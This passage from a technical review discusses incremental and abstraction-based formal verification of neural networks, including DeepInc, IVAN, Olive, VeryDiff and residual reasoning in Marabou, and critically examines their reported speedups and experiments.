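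Each changed weight w was replaced with a number drawn uniformly from between (1 − γ)w and (1 + γ)w, so the rate γ limits the size of the change. One series of tests changed all the weights, with γ at 0.1%, 1%, 3% or 5%. Another changed a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the weights, with γ at 1%, 3% or 5%.

DeepInc was faster than Marabou in 81% of cases, and Marabou's total running time was 2.003 times as long. Both timed out once, on the same case. On the safety properties, DeepInc was more than 100 times as fast in 11 cases, but the two were fairly close on local robustness.

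The gain was 61% on UNSAT queries and 4,101% on SAT queries. If a gain of 100% means twice as fast, DeepInc was about 1.6 times as fast on UNSAT queries and 42 times as fast on SAT queries. If these figures and the overall factor of two all compare total running times, SAT queries accounted for about a fifth of Marabou's time and 1% of DeepInc's. The speedup for a user with many UNSAT queries should therefore be closer to 1.6.

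The abstract mistakenly places the largest gains, of several orders of magnitude, in cases where the property holds both before and after the change. The results in the body show that it should refer to properties that fail. The abstract also concludes from these gains that DeepInc is outstanding at finding counterexamples, but a property that holds has none. *Incremental Verification for Neural Network*, the journal version by Liu, Chi and colleagues (2025), refers to properties that fail. Its abstract reports a significant speedup, even over αβ-CROWN, for networks that violate the property both before and after the change.

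DeepInc does well on SAT queries because it goes directly to the leaf that contained the old counterexample. In more than 90% of the SAT queries where it beat Marabou, the new counterexample was in that same leaf. The solver that Bosman and colleagues tested, which became slower on SAT queries, continued a general search from the old tree instead.

A much simpler program might achieve most of this gain by evaluating the new network at the old counterexample and, if that fails, moving the point a short distance towards a violation. In the example with a weight of 0.57, raising x1 from 0.675 to 0.75 and leaving x2 at 0.05 gives y = 0.325. Yang and colleagues describe a similar optimisation, a gradient-based attack that keeps the phases of the old SAT leaf, but switched it off for the experiment to keep the comparison fair. They did not compare DeepInc with an attack that starts from the old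 counterexample, so the value of the old search tree on SAT queries is uncertain.

### How many old refutations survived

Yang and colleagues measured how often DeepInc refuted an UNSAT leaf without a fresh Reluplex search. They also calculated this rate for the cases where DeepInc was slower than Marabou.

| Weights changed | Leaves refuted directly, all cases | Leaves refuted directly, slower UNSAT cases |
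|---|---|---|
| All, by up to 0.1% | 89.0% | 86.2% |
| All, by up to 1% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| All, by up to 3% | 89.4% | 65.6% |
| All, by up to 5% | 85.8% | 84.4% |
| Some, by up to 1–5% | 88.5% | 83.4% |

Yang and colleagues conclude from the middle column that their method is stable for changes of up to 5%. But the rate barely depends on the size of the change. If new weights were the main reason for failed checks, a change of 0.1% should cause far fewer failures than one of 5%. Most of the failures probably have another cause. Marabou may have needed a long local search to refute some leaves, and a few linear programs may be unable to replace that search even when the weights stay the same. Running DeepInc on the unmodified networks would show how many leaves fail for this reason.

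The right-hand column also casts doubt on the paper's explanation of the slow cases, which is that the incremental proofs mostly fail. The evidence supports this explanation for SAT queries, because whenever DeepInc was slower, the new counterexample lay outside the old SAT leaf. DeepInc had to search that leaf in full, and probably many others, before it found a counterexample. For UNSAT queries, however, DeepInc still refuted between 66% and 86% of the leaves directly, and four of the five rates are within about five percentage points of the overall figure.

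Failed checks therefore explain at most part of the delay. One hard leaf can take longer than thousands of easy ones, so a percentage of leaves does not measure the time spent on them. Checking the leaves also takes time even when every check succeeds. A tree with 10,000 leaves needs 100,000 linear programs if each leaf needs ten. DeepInc also keeps every unnecessary split that Marabou made, such as the split on x3 in the half of the two-input example where x4 is inactive, so it has more leaves to check.

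### Which part of the old search helps?

Restoring the old basis by Gaussian elimination is a major step in the published algorithm, but Yang and colleagues skipped it in the experiment. During testing, they found that it rarely helped, because DeepInc could usually refute a leaf just as quickly with different basic variables. They instead continued from whatever tableau the solver had at that point.

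The old row adds so little because the row test in step 4 cannot refute a leaf that step 2 fails to refute. If step 2 fails, its linear program has a solution. That solution satisfies all the new equations, and therefore every row that elimination can derive from them. It also lies within the bounds from step 3, which are the smallest and largest values that each variable takes in any solution. Since a point within the bounds satisfies the row, the test cannot find a contradiction. Tightening the input ranges can still succeed, as it did at w = 0.5, because new bounds on the neurons also shrink the triangles.

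The basis matters when the solver has only the row test. In the original example, the output row refuted the leaf only after a pivot. With a linear program, the choice of basis doesn't matter because the program takes every combination of the equations into account.

The version of DeepInc that Yang and colleagues tested reuses the leaves of the old tree and the location of the counterexample. It also solves linear programs that tighten the bounds at each UNSAT leaf, and this tightening would help a search from scratch too. Yang and colleagues do not report a run of Marabou with the same tightening at each node, so it is unclear how much of the factor of 1.6 on UNSAT queries comes from reuse and how much from better bounds.

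### Would it work if the answer changed?

In the timed experiment, every modified network had the same answer as the original. Repeating the old answer would have been correct every time, although it would have proved nothing. The measured speedups therefore apply only to modifications that do not change the answer.

An engineer who repairs a network hopes to change the answer from SAT to UNSAT. DeepInc is poorly suited to this case. It first searches the old SAT leaf in full, which after a successful repair contains no counterexample, and then does the same for every unvisited leaf. It has no old refutations to reuse for any of these. It can save work only on the leaves it reaches last, and there may be few of them if Marabou found the original counterexample early.

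If the answer changes from UNSAT to SAT, the old tree doesn't show where the new counterexample might be, so DeepInc has to check the leaves until it finds one it can no longer refute.

Random changes are also milder than the changes made by training. Each hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons, so a neuron in the next layer adds up 50 signals. If those signals are equally strong and every weight changes at random by up to 5%, most of the changes cancel out, and the sum typically moves by about 0.2 times the strength of one signal. If every weight changes by the full 5% and all the changes push the sum in the same direction, it moves by 2.5 times that strength. Gradient descent changes weights in whatever direction reduces the loss, so a repair capped at 5% can alter a network's behaviour far more than random noise of the same size.

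### Repairing one property without breaking others

Yang and colleagues also used DeepInc in a repair method. The usual aim of repair is to make a network satisfy a property it violates while changing as few of its decisions as possible. They define a stricter task, multi-objective repair, in which the repaired network must also satisfy a given set of other properties. That set may be too large to include in the training objective. For example, a developer might want local robustness around thousands of inputs.

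Yang and colleagues keep the repaired network's weights close to the originals. None of their random changes of up to 5% had affected any answer, so they reasoned that a repair within the same limit would probably leave the other properties intact. They started from ART, an existing method that trains a network with a loss based on bounds for a whole input region. When that loss reaches zero, the property is proved. They added a cap on how far each weight may move from its original value.

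With the cap in place, many runs never reached a loss of zero. The bounds are loose, so the loss can stay positive even when the network already satisfies the property. The modified method therefore interrupts training when the loss falls below a small threshold and calls DeepInc for an exact answer. If DeepInc returns UNSAT, the repair is complete.

The experiments tested the method on five ACAS Xu networks that violate property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never have the highest score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The repair also had to preserve safety properties 1, 3 and 4 and ten robustness properties, half with a radius of 0.025 and half with 0.05. The baselines were plain ART; CARE, which looks for the weights responsible for a fault and modifies them; and PRDNN, which turns repair into a linear program.

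In the table, the columns for properties 1 to 4 give the number of networks, out of five, that satisfied that property after repair. A timeout counts as a failure. The last column gives the average share of robustness properties that still held.

| Method | Property 2 (the one to repair) | Property 1 | Property 3 | Property 4 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 72% |
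| PRDNN | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| ART | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 68% |
| ART with DeepInc, 1% cap | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 70% |
| ART with DeepInc, 3% cap | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 74% |
| ART with DeepInc, 5% cap | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 76% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that their method preserves more properties than existing ones. This holds for CARE and PRDNN, but plain ART repaired property 2 in all five networks and preserved the other three safety properties in each, which none of the capped versions did. Their method did better than ART only on robustness. With the 5% cap, 38 of the 50 robustness properties held, compared with 34 for ART, and a difference of four across five networks could easily be chance.

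The caps also show why the original reasoning is weak. A cap tight enough to preserve the properties that hold also tends to preserve the violation. With a cap of 1%, the method repaired none of the five networks, and one of them ended up violating property 1.

It repaired three networks with changes capped at 5%, so changes of this size can turn SAT into UNSAT when training determines their direction. DeepInc had to prove that the violation was gone for these networks, a task the timed experiment left out. Yang and colleagues do not report how long those proofs took, or how long Marabou would have taken to produce them from scratch.

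## What do other complete verifiers carry over to a changed network?

Yang and colleagues still measured a speedup when they skipped restoring the old basis, the only step in DeepInc that came from Simplex. The rest of the method mainly needs the leaves of an old search tree and a way to compute bounds, and every branch-and-bound verifier has both. IVAN, I-IVAN and Olive reuse old search trees without an SMT solver, so their results help show how much of the gain depends on SMT machinery. Another approach bounds how far the new network's outputs can move from the old network's, without using the search tree.

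### Starting from the old leaves

In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) call the record of case splits a specification tree. IVAN keeps this tree and, for each node, a lower bound on the margin by which the outputs satisfy the rule. A node is proved if its bound is zero or more. Otherwise, the verifier has to split the node or find a real counterexample.

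IVAN's worked example is a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and four ReLUs, whose output must be at least −14. On the original network, the lower bound on the output plus 14 is −7 at the root, so the verifier has to split, and it needs four splits to prove the property. The resulting tree has nine nodes, including five leaves, and each node takes one bounding call. On a second network with slightly different weights, a search from scratch builds the same tree and makes nine calls. IVAN can start from the five old leaves, which all still verify, so it makes only five.

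In general, a search that starts from a tree with s nodes and finishes with f nodes makes

f − (s − 1)/2

bounding calls. For the full old tree, this gives 9 − 4 = 5. A tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes, so skipping the internal nodes saves slightly less than half of the calls. A larger gain requires a smaller final tree, and IVAN gets one by removing splits that helped little the first time.

### Removing poor splits

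IVAN scores a split by how much it raised the bound in the half where it helped less:

score = min(bound of left half, bound of right half) − bound of parent

In the two-input network, splitting on x4 lowers the interval bound on y from 1.28 to 0.32 in the inactive half but leaves it at 1.28 in the active half. The score is zero because one half is as hard as the original problem.

A verifier may split on the same ReLU at many nodes, so IVAN averages that ReLU's scores over the tree. It then combines the average with the score H from its usual splitting heuristic:

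new score = αH + (1 − α)(average − θ)

The threshold θ separates helpful splits from poor ones, and α sets the weight given to the usual heuristic. In the worked example, searching from scratch with a better split order needs only five bounding calls, the same number as reusing the old leaves.

To combine the two ideas, IVAN prunes the old tree before using it. When a split scores no more than θ, IVAN deletes it and keeps the subtree under only one of its halves. It chooses the half whose bound was closest to the parent's, since splits that helped there will probably help the parent too. In the worked example, IVAN deletes the poor split at the root, along with one half of the tree. The remaining tree has five nodes, three of them leaves. All three leaves verify on the new network, so IVAN makes three bounding calls instead of nine.

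Pruning can't cause a wrong answer. Every remaining split has both phases below it, so the leaves still cover every input. If IVAN removed a split that the new network needs, the bound at some leaf will be negative, and IVAN will split that leaf again.

### When the old leaves are certain to verify

Ugare and colleagues also prove a limit within which a change to the last layer leaves the old proof intact:

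‖E‖ ≤ m / (‖c‖ η)

Here E contains the changes to the weights, and ‖E‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The vector c contains the rule's coefficients, m is the smallest bound among the leaves, and η is the greatest length the relaxation allows for the last hidden layer's output vector. The change moves the network's outputs by at most ‖E‖η, and therefore the margin by at most ‖c‖‖E‖η. If the change is within the limit, this is no more than m, so every leaf still verifies.

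Suppose the rule for the two-input network is y < 1.35. Interval arithmetic proves that y is at most 1.28, so m is 0.07. Since x5 is at most 0.8 and x6 is at most 1.6, η is about 1.79, and ‖c‖ is 1 because there is one output. The proof therefore still holds after any change to the two output weights whose length is at most 0.039.

Within this limit, the user doesn't need to check the leaves, because the theorem already proves the rule for the new network. Ugare and colleagues instead use the theorem to calculate the speedup from reusing leaves. Under a stricter version of the limit, every bound that was inconclusive in the old search stays inconclusive, so a search from scratch has to rebuild the whole tree. The speedup is then the number of nodes divided by the number of leaves, which is 1.8 in the worked example and always less than 2.

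The theorem doesn't cover changes to earlier layers, so it doesn't apply to most of the updates in their experiments.

### How much IVAN gained

Ugare and colleagues tested local robustness on two networks for MNIST digits and three for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They updated each network by quantizing its weights to 16-bit or 8-bit integers. They compared IVAN with a baseline branch-and-bound verifier. Both computed bounds by linear programming with the triangle relaxation and used the same basic splitting heuristic.

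The table shows the ratio of the baseline's total time to IVAN's on the queries that the baseline solved. In each cell, the first number is for 16-bit weights and the second for 8-bit weights.

| Network (ReLUs) | Old leaves only | New order of splits only | Full IVAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected (512) | 2.51 / 1.07 | 2.71 / 1.64 | 4.43 / 2.02 |
| MNIST, convolutional (9,508) | 1.62 / 1.27 | 2.15 / 1.34 | 3.09 / 1.71 |
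| CIFAR-10, basic (4,852) | 1.02 / 1.08 | 1.57 / 1.53 | 2.52 / 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10, wide (6,244) | 1.43 / 0.75 | 1.51 / 1.62 | 1.87 / 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10, deep (6,756) | 1.64 / 1.15 | 2.29 / 1.13 | 3.21 / 1.25 |

Knowing which splits had worked helped more than keeping the leaves in nine of the ten cases. This knowledge helps the verifier search in a better order but doesn't prove anything about the new network. The full method did better than either part alone, also in nine of the ten cases. It solved 13 queries on which the baseline timed out, and never timed out on a query that the baseline solved.

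Reusing only the old leaves gave a speedup of 2.51 in one case, although the theorem limits such speedups to less than 2. The theorem assumes that both searches end with the same tree and that every bounding call takes equally long, so at least one of these assumptions must have failed.

Ugare and colleagues report a geometric mean speedup of 2.4 for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They presumably averaged differently, because the ten values in the last column have a geometric mean of about 2.2.

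A few hard queries account for most of the gain. The original network's tree had more than five nodes for only 64 of the 660 queries the baseline solved. On easy queries, IVAN was about as fast as the baseline or slightly slower. The largest speedup, a factor of 43, came from an MNIST query that took the baseline 75.5 seconds and IVAN 1.7. The baseline had built a tree of 345 nodes, while IVAN had to bound only 14 leaves. This query took up about 42% of the baseline's time on the fully connected network with 16-bit weights. Without it, the speedup on that network would be about 2.7 instead of 4.4.

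IVAN can also reuse a tree whose splits cut the input region into boxes instead of fixing phases. Ugare and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu, comparing it with the verifier RefineZono. Total time fell by a factor of 9.5 with 16-bit weights and 3.1 with 8-bit weights, and they report a geometric mean speedup of 3.8. The gains were larger here, probably because the trees were larger. With 16-bit weights, the baseline's trees averaged 285 nodes.

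IVAN's speedup also tends to shrink as the weights change more. Rounding to 16-bit integers changes the weights far less than rounding to 8-bit ones, because a 16-bit integer has 256 times as many levels. IVAN's speedup was larger with 16-bit rounding on all five image networks and on ACAS Xu. Ugare and colleagues also tried random changes to every weight. With changes of 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast as the baseline. At 5%, it was still faster on four of the five networks, though by less than 10% on three of them, and it took almost twice as long as the baseline on the fifth, the convolutional MNIST network. At 10%, it was slower on four of the five. DeepInc's tests with random changes covered only the much smaller ACAS Xu networks.

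Ugare and colleagues also tried warm-starting the commercial optimiser Gurobi and found no significant speedup. Gurobi's warm start begins from a good solution to the old problem, which helps it discard worse ones. SYMPHONY, the solver that Bosman and colleagues used for changed radii, keeps the old search tree, and this did speed up UNSAT queries. The two experiments differ in other ways, but both results fit the view that the search tree is the useful part to carry over.

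IVAN's method has since spread to other tasks. De Palma and colleagues credit it as the inspiration for the reuse of leaves in FaVeX.

### Looking for counterexamples first

DeepInc gained most on SAT queries, where it starts at the leaf that contained the old counterexample. IVAN treats all the old leaves alike. *Improved Incremental Verification for Neural Networks* (Tang, 2024) introduces I-IVAN, a verifier that first checks the subproblems that contained counterexamples in the original network and also reuses information from the old bounding calls. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, I-IVAN was up to 7.71 times as fast as IVAN.

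If the old network satisfied the rule, there is no old counterexample to start from. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, rank the old leaves even in this case. Their verifier, Olive, uses two properties of each leaf:

- **Depth.** A deep leaf has more fixed phases and therefore fewer relaxed ReLUs, so a counterexample to the relaxed problem is more likely to be real.
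- **Bound.** A leaf with a low bound came closest to breaking the rule on the old network, so a small change is more likely to push it over the limit.

One leaf clearly ranks above another if it is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. When the measures disagree, the two versions of Olive handle this differently. The greedy version takes the deepest leaf and uses the bound only to break ties.

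In one of their examples, the old tree has four leaves at the same depth, with bounds of 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, so the old network satisfied the rule. The new network breaks it. A search from scratch makes six bounding calls before it finds a counterexample, and IVAN makes three. Olive starts with the leaf with the lowest bound, 0.5, and finds a counterexample on the first call.

The old ranking can also mislead the solver. On another modified network, the same leaf looks promising but contains no counterexample, and the greedy version makes six calls because it explores everything below that leaf before moving on. The balanced version needs only four. It treats the leaves like a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, a standard problem in statistics known as the multi-armed bandit, and repeatedly picks the leaf v with the highest value of

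R(v) + c √(2 ln N / n(v))

Here R(v) is a reward based on depth and bound, N is the number of nodes the new search has explored in total, and n(v) is the number below v. The second term is larger for leaves that Olive has explored less, and c controls how much this matters. The reward becomes infinite when Olive finds a real counterexample and minus infinity when it proves the leaf. Otherwise,

R = σ · depth/K + (1 − σ) · p/p_min

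where K is the number of ReLUs in the network, p is the leaf's latest bound and p_min is the lowest bound in the old tree. With thousands of ReLUs, depth/K is close to zero for a typical leaf, so at the default setting, σ = 0.5, the reward depends almost entirely on the bound.

An experiment on 375 queries compared two rewards, each using only one of the two measures. The verifier was 7.67 times as fast as IVAN with one reward and 5.33 times as fast with the other. Zhang and colleagues attribute the faster result to the bound, but the values of σ they list imply that it came from the other measure, so it isn't clear which works better.

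### How much the ordering helped

Zhang and colleagues altered five image classifiers to make 15 new networks and ran 1,445 robustness queries on them. They made most of the changes by pruning, here setting some weights to zero, and the rest by 8-bit quantization. For each image, they chose a radius that gave the original network a fairly large search tree, usually 100 to 500 nodes. This avoids the many easy queries in IVAN's experiments, but it favours methods that reuse the tree.

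The table gives average speedups over a branch-and-bound search from scratch, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. The CIFAR-10 rows give the range over three pruning levels (0.1%, 1% and 3%).

| Network and change | IVAN | Olive, greedy | Olive, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, 8-bit | 3.59 | 3.28 | 2.51 |
| MNIST, 2 layers, 7% pruned | 1.60 | 1.75 | 1.73 |
| MNIST, 2 layers, 12% pruned | 2.31 | 34.89 | 35.98 |
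| MNIST, 4 layers, 8-bit | 1.78 | 2.15 | 2.14 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, 7% pruned | 1.59 | 2.16 | 2.18 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, 12% pruned | 2.92 | 14.74 | 14.99 |
| CIFAR-10, basic | 1.74–1.79 | 2.31–2.56 | 2.29–2.58 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1.88–1.92 | 2.79–3.19 | 2.78–3.21 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.74–1.98 | 2.79–7.51 | 2.78–7.34 |

Both versions of Olive had higher average speedups than IVAN on 14 of the 15 networks. The advantage came from SAT queries. On UNSAT queries, Olive and IVAN were about equally fast, because a proof has to cover every leaf, so the order in which leaves are visited makes little difference. The balanced version was hardly better than the greedy one on average, despite its more elaborate search.

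However, IVAN solved more of the queries on which the search from scratch timed out. It solved 105, compared with 78 for greedy Olive and 85 for balanced Olive. These totals are approximate because the published results for the incremental methods are identical for two different networks at 3% pruning, probably through a copying error. IVAN may have solved more of these queries because it prunes the old tree, while Olive starts from the full tree. A verifier could prune the tree first and then rank the remaining leaves. Zhang and colleagues leave the choice of splits to future work.

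They also report that αβ-CROWN, run from scratch, was usually about as fast as the basic branch-and-bound search and at most 2.28 times as fast. This makes the incremental methods look better than the strongest conventional verifier. But αβ-CROWN is designed for graphics processors, and they describe the test machine only by its 60 virtual processor cores and memory. The comparison may therefore be a poor guide to αβ-CROWN's speed on the hardware it normally uses.

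### When the old tree makes verification slower

Zhang and colleagues pruned two of the CIFAR-10 networks more heavily to see when reuse stops helping. At pruning rates up to 3%, all the incremental methods were faster than a search from scratch. At 7%, they took about 14 times as long as a search from scratch on the basic network and 8 times as long on the deep one. At 12%, they took about 50 times as long on the basic network and 33 times as long on the deep one.

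The change is abrupt, and IVAN and both versions of Olive have identical figures at these levels. One possible explanation is that pruning made the queries easy. If a single bounding call can prove the rule for the new network, a method that starts from 50 old leaves still makes 50 calls, whatever order it visits them in. DeepInc avoids this by bounding the whole input region before using the old tree. IVAN and Olive could add the same check with one extra bounding call.

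The MNIST networks still gained at 7% and 12%, so there is no single percentage at which a tree becomes useless. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work to predict from the two networks whether reuse will help.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

A proof can also carry over without any search. Suppose the old network's output never exceeds M, and the new network's output differs from it by at most d on any input. Then the new output never exceeds M + d, and the rule still holds if it allows outputs up to M + d.

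In the two-input network, changing the weight on x5 from 0.4 to 0.44 moves y by 0.04x5, which is at most 0.032. The old maximum was 1.28, so the new one is at most 1.312, and the rule y < 1.35 still holds. The theorem from Ugare and colleagues does not cover this case, because the change has length 0.04 and the limit is 0.039. The theorem uses only the size of the change, so it has to allow for the worst direction. The direct calculation also uses the fact that only the weight on x5 has changed.

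For a classifier, the relevant margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. If every score can move by up to d, the gap can shrink by up to 2d, so the old gap has to be larger than 2d.

One bound on the difference can be reused for many properties. If an engineer knows d for an input region after a repair, every property that the old network satisfied there by a large enough margin still holds, and only the others need a new proof. The property the repair was meant to fix will usually need one, since the old network violated it.

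This requires a tight value of d, and verifying the two networks separately doesn't provide one. In the example, the old output lies between 0 and 1.28 and the new one between 0 and 1.312. Subtracting these ranges only shows that the outputs differ by at most 1.312, because it doesn't account for both networks receiving the same input.

Differential verification, which Paulsen and colleagues introduced in 2020 with a tool called ReluDiff, follows the difference through the layers instead. If x and x′ are the values entering a layer in the old and new networks, and W and W′ are the weights, then

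W′x′ − Wx = W′(x′ − x) + (W′ − W)x

plus any change in the biases. The first term passes on the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of this layer's new weights. A ReLU never increases a difference. If the weight −0.7 in the first layer becomes −0.72, x3 moves by at most 0.02, x5 by at most 0.02, and y by at most 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2025) presents VeryDiff, a faster tool of this kind. It represents sets of values as zonotopes, in which each neuron's value is a constant plus a weighted sum of shared variables between −1 and 1. The shared variables capture how neurons vary together, which plain ranges can't do. VeryDiff propagates one zonotope for each network and a third for their difference. If the bounds are too loose, it tightens them by splitting the problem.

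*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses two copies of the same network to illustrate the benefit of computing a zonotope for the difference between networks. That zonotope gives an output difference of exactly zero, while subtracting the two networks' separate zonotopes gives a range that includes nonzero differences that can't occur.

### What VeryDiff's speedups measure

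VeryDiff checks whether two networks are equivalent, and Teuber and colleagues tested it on three definitions of equivalence. The first, ε-equivalence, requires that the outputs differ by less than ε for every input in a region. The margin argument depends on this kind of bound. VeryDiff's median speedup over other tools was more than 10-fold in eight of nine comparisons and 4.5-fold in the ninth. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider, its median speedup over αβ-CROWN was more than 300-fold.

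The second meaning, Top-1 equivalence, requires that both networks always choose the same label. Here, following the difference between the networks didn't help and even slowed the tool down. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limitation applies to differential verification in general. If two labels have nearly equal scores, even a tiny difference between the networks can change which label scores higher, so a small d doesn't guarantee that the networks choose the same one.

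They therefore proposed a third property, which requires the same label only where the old network is confident. This restores a margin, because classifiers usually convert scores into probabilities with softmax, and a label with softmax probability p has a score at least ln(p/(1 − p)) higher than any other label's. At 90% confidence, the gap is at least 2.2, so the label can't change if every score moves by less than 1.1. VeryDiff certified 327% more queries of this kind than αβ-CROWN.

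These figures can't be compared with the speedups of DeepInc, IVAN or Olive. Those tools check whether a new network satisfies a given property, and their speedups are measured against proving that property from scratch. VeryDiff is measured against other methods of comparing two networks. An equivalence proof shows that the new network is safe only if the old one was proved safe with a large enough margin.

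Search trees could supply those margins, because IVAN and Olive already store a bound for every leaf. The smallest bound is a margin for the whole region. If the leaves are boxes of inputs, or if only the last layer has changed, a verifier could also apply the argument to each leaf separately. For example, if the leaf bounds were 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 and the difference was at most 0.55, it would need to recheck only the last leaf.

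This shortcut isn't safe for splits on phases when earlier layers have changed, because an input may have different phases in the two networks. It could then move from the leaf with the small margin to one that the verifier has skipped. To be safe, the verifier would have to check the new network on every input in the old leaf, so its query would have to include the old network's constraints.

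## Can one hard query be solved as a series of easier, related ones?

A verifier can also create a series of related queries. When a query is too hard, the verifier first solves a simplified version, chosen so that if it is UNSAT, the original is too. If the simplified version is SAT, the verifier adds detail and tries again. Every query in the series covers the entire input region, whereas input splitting divides the region into parts that inherit conflicts from the whole. The series saves time if a simplified query gives the answer, or if work on the simplified queries speeds up the more detailed ones.

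### Merging neurons into a smaller network

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, simplify a query by shrinking the network. Their rules have the form y ≤ c for a single output y, and other rules usually need only a few extra neurons to fit this form. The smaller, abstract network's output must be at least as high as the original's on every input. If the abstract network's output never exceeds c, the original's can't either.

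Building such a network requires knowing how each neuron affects the output. A neuron is increasing if raising its value raises the output, and decreasing if raising its value lowers the output. Many neurons do both, through different connections. The method therefore first replaces each neuron with up to four copies, which keep its incoming weights and divide its outgoing weights among them. Each copy is either increasing or decreasing, and its outgoing weights all have the same sign. The network still computes the same function.

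Two copies of the same kind in the same layer can then merge. The merged neuron's outgoing weights are the sums of the old ones. Each incoming weight is the larger of the old two if the neurons are increasing, and the smaller if they are decreasing. Merging this way raises the output as long as the layer's inputs are never negative, which is always true of ReLU outputs.

In the two-input network, both hidden neurons are increasing and have positive outgoing weights. The inputs can be negative, so let a = x1 + 1 and b = x2 + 1, which lie between 0 and 2. Then

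x3 = 0.2a − 0.7b + 0.4,  x4 = 0.8a − 0.8b

The merged neuron m takes the larger number from each pair, including the constants, and its outgoing weight is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1:

m = 0.8a − 0.7b + 0.4,  y′ = ReLU(m)

Since m is at least as large as both x3 and x4, y′ is at least as large as y. The largest possible y′ is 2, so this network with a single ReLU is enough to prove y ≤ 2 for the original. It isn't enough to prove y ≤ 1.3, because the solver would find the corner (1, −1), where y′ is 2 but the original output is only 1.28. This counterexample is spurious, so the solver has to restore the two neurons.

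In larger networks, the solver restores one neuron at a time and uses the spurious counterexample to choose which one. Elboher and colleagues give an example in which three neurons with incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3) are merged into one with weights (4, −1). At the counterexample (1, 0), the original neurons have the values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has the value 4. The method multiplies the change in a weight by the change in the neuron's value, which gives scores of 9, 0 and 4. The first neuron scores highest, so the method separates it and leaves the other two merged. Restoring a neuron never raises the abstract network's output and never takes it below the original network's. In the worst case the solver restores every neuron, so the method is complete if the underlying verifier is.

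On ACAS Xu, the copying step can turn 300 ReLUs into 1,200, but merging as far as possible leaves at most 24, four in each hidden layer. Elboher and colleagues compared Marabou with and without abstraction, with a limit of 20 hours per query. On 90 safety queries, abstraction raised the number solved from 35 to 58, and the median time on queries that both versions solved fell from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. On 900 robustness queries, the median fell from 15 seconds to 0.026, but so did the number solved, from 893 to 805. Abstraction was fast when a coarse network was enough, but otherwise the solver could spend hours on a long series of networks, starting from scratch each time.

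### Keeping part of the search after a refinement

Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, showed how to reuse some of the work done on one abstract network when verifying the next. Restoring a neuron changes weights, and old conflicts may no longer hold after an arbitrary change of weights. Restoring a neuron, however, can only lower the network's output or leave it unchanged.

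In their example, the output must not exceed 14. While searching the abstract network, the verifier refutes the branch in which a merged neuron v is active. With v inactive, it finds that the input (0, 1) is a counterexample, with an output of 16. The original network outputs 9 for that input, so the verifier splits v back into two neurons, v1 and v2. It also records the clause (v1 inactive ∨ v2 inactive) for the refined network. If it later makes v1 active, it can set v2 to inactive without exploring the alternative.

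To see why this is sound, suppose some input makes the refined network's output exceed 14 while v1 is active. On the same input, v is at least as large as v1, because v's incoming weights are at least as large and the values they multiply are not negative. So v is active in the abstract network. The abstract output also exceeds 14, since it is at least as high as the refined one. But the verifier has already shown that the abstract output cannot exceed 14 while v is active.

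This argument does not depend on v2, so it rules out v1 or, by symmetry, v2 being active at all. The verifier could therefore fix both neurons as inactive immediately. Elboher and colleagues did not use this stronger conclusion, and the published clause only forbids both neurons from being active together.

Most refuted branches fix other phases besides that of v. The verifier may then apply the clause only if three conditions hold:

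1. The splits on neurons in earlier layers, and on the other neurons in v's layer, are the same as in the refuted branch.
2. The splits on v1 and v2 correspond to the old split on v.
3. In all later layers, every increasing neuron is active and every decreasing neuron is inactive.

The third condition is needed because refinement changes the values in later layers. It can lower an increasing neuron's value but can't raise it. If the neuron is active in the refined network, it was also active in the abstract one, so the input belonged to the refuted branch. If the neuron is inactive in the refined network, it may still have been active in the abstract one, and the input may then have belonged to a branch that the verifier never refuted. The reverse holds for decreasing neurons.

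The published condition covers every later neuron, although the argument requires it only for those whose phases appear in the conflict. For a merged neuron in the first of six hidden layers, the verifier would have to fix the phase of every neuron in the other five layers before it could use the clause. The condition therefore probably rules out many sound uses of the clause.

### Residual reasoning in Marabou

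Earlier abstraction methods could treat the verifier as a black box, but residual reasoning has to change how the verifier searches. Elboher and colleagues modified Marabou to do this and called the result AR⁴. It stores the clauses, a list of merged neurons, and the splits on the current path. When it refutes a branch, it adds the path to the clauses. When it refines the network, it undoes the most recent merge and rewrites the clauses for the new neurons. For an increasing neuron, "v inactive" becomes "v1 inactive ∨ v2 inactive", and for a decreasing one, "v active" becomes "v1 active ∨ v2 active". After every split or dead end, AR⁴ checks whether the conditions hold and, if so, fixes any phases the clauses imply.

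The experiment tested four safety properties and 20 robustness properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with a two-hour limit per query. The baseline was the 2019 version of Marabou with abstraction, which starts over after each refinement. Elboher and colleagues counted two runs as tied if they finished within five seconds of each other.

| | Abstraction only | With residual reasoning |
|---|---|---|
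| Timeouts, robustness (900 queries) | 116 | 95 |
| Timeouts, safety (180 queries) | 9 | 7 |
| Queries solved faster than by the other version | 119 | 188 |
| Queries that only this version solved | 5 | 28 |
| Average search-tree states visited | 7.2 | 5.6 |

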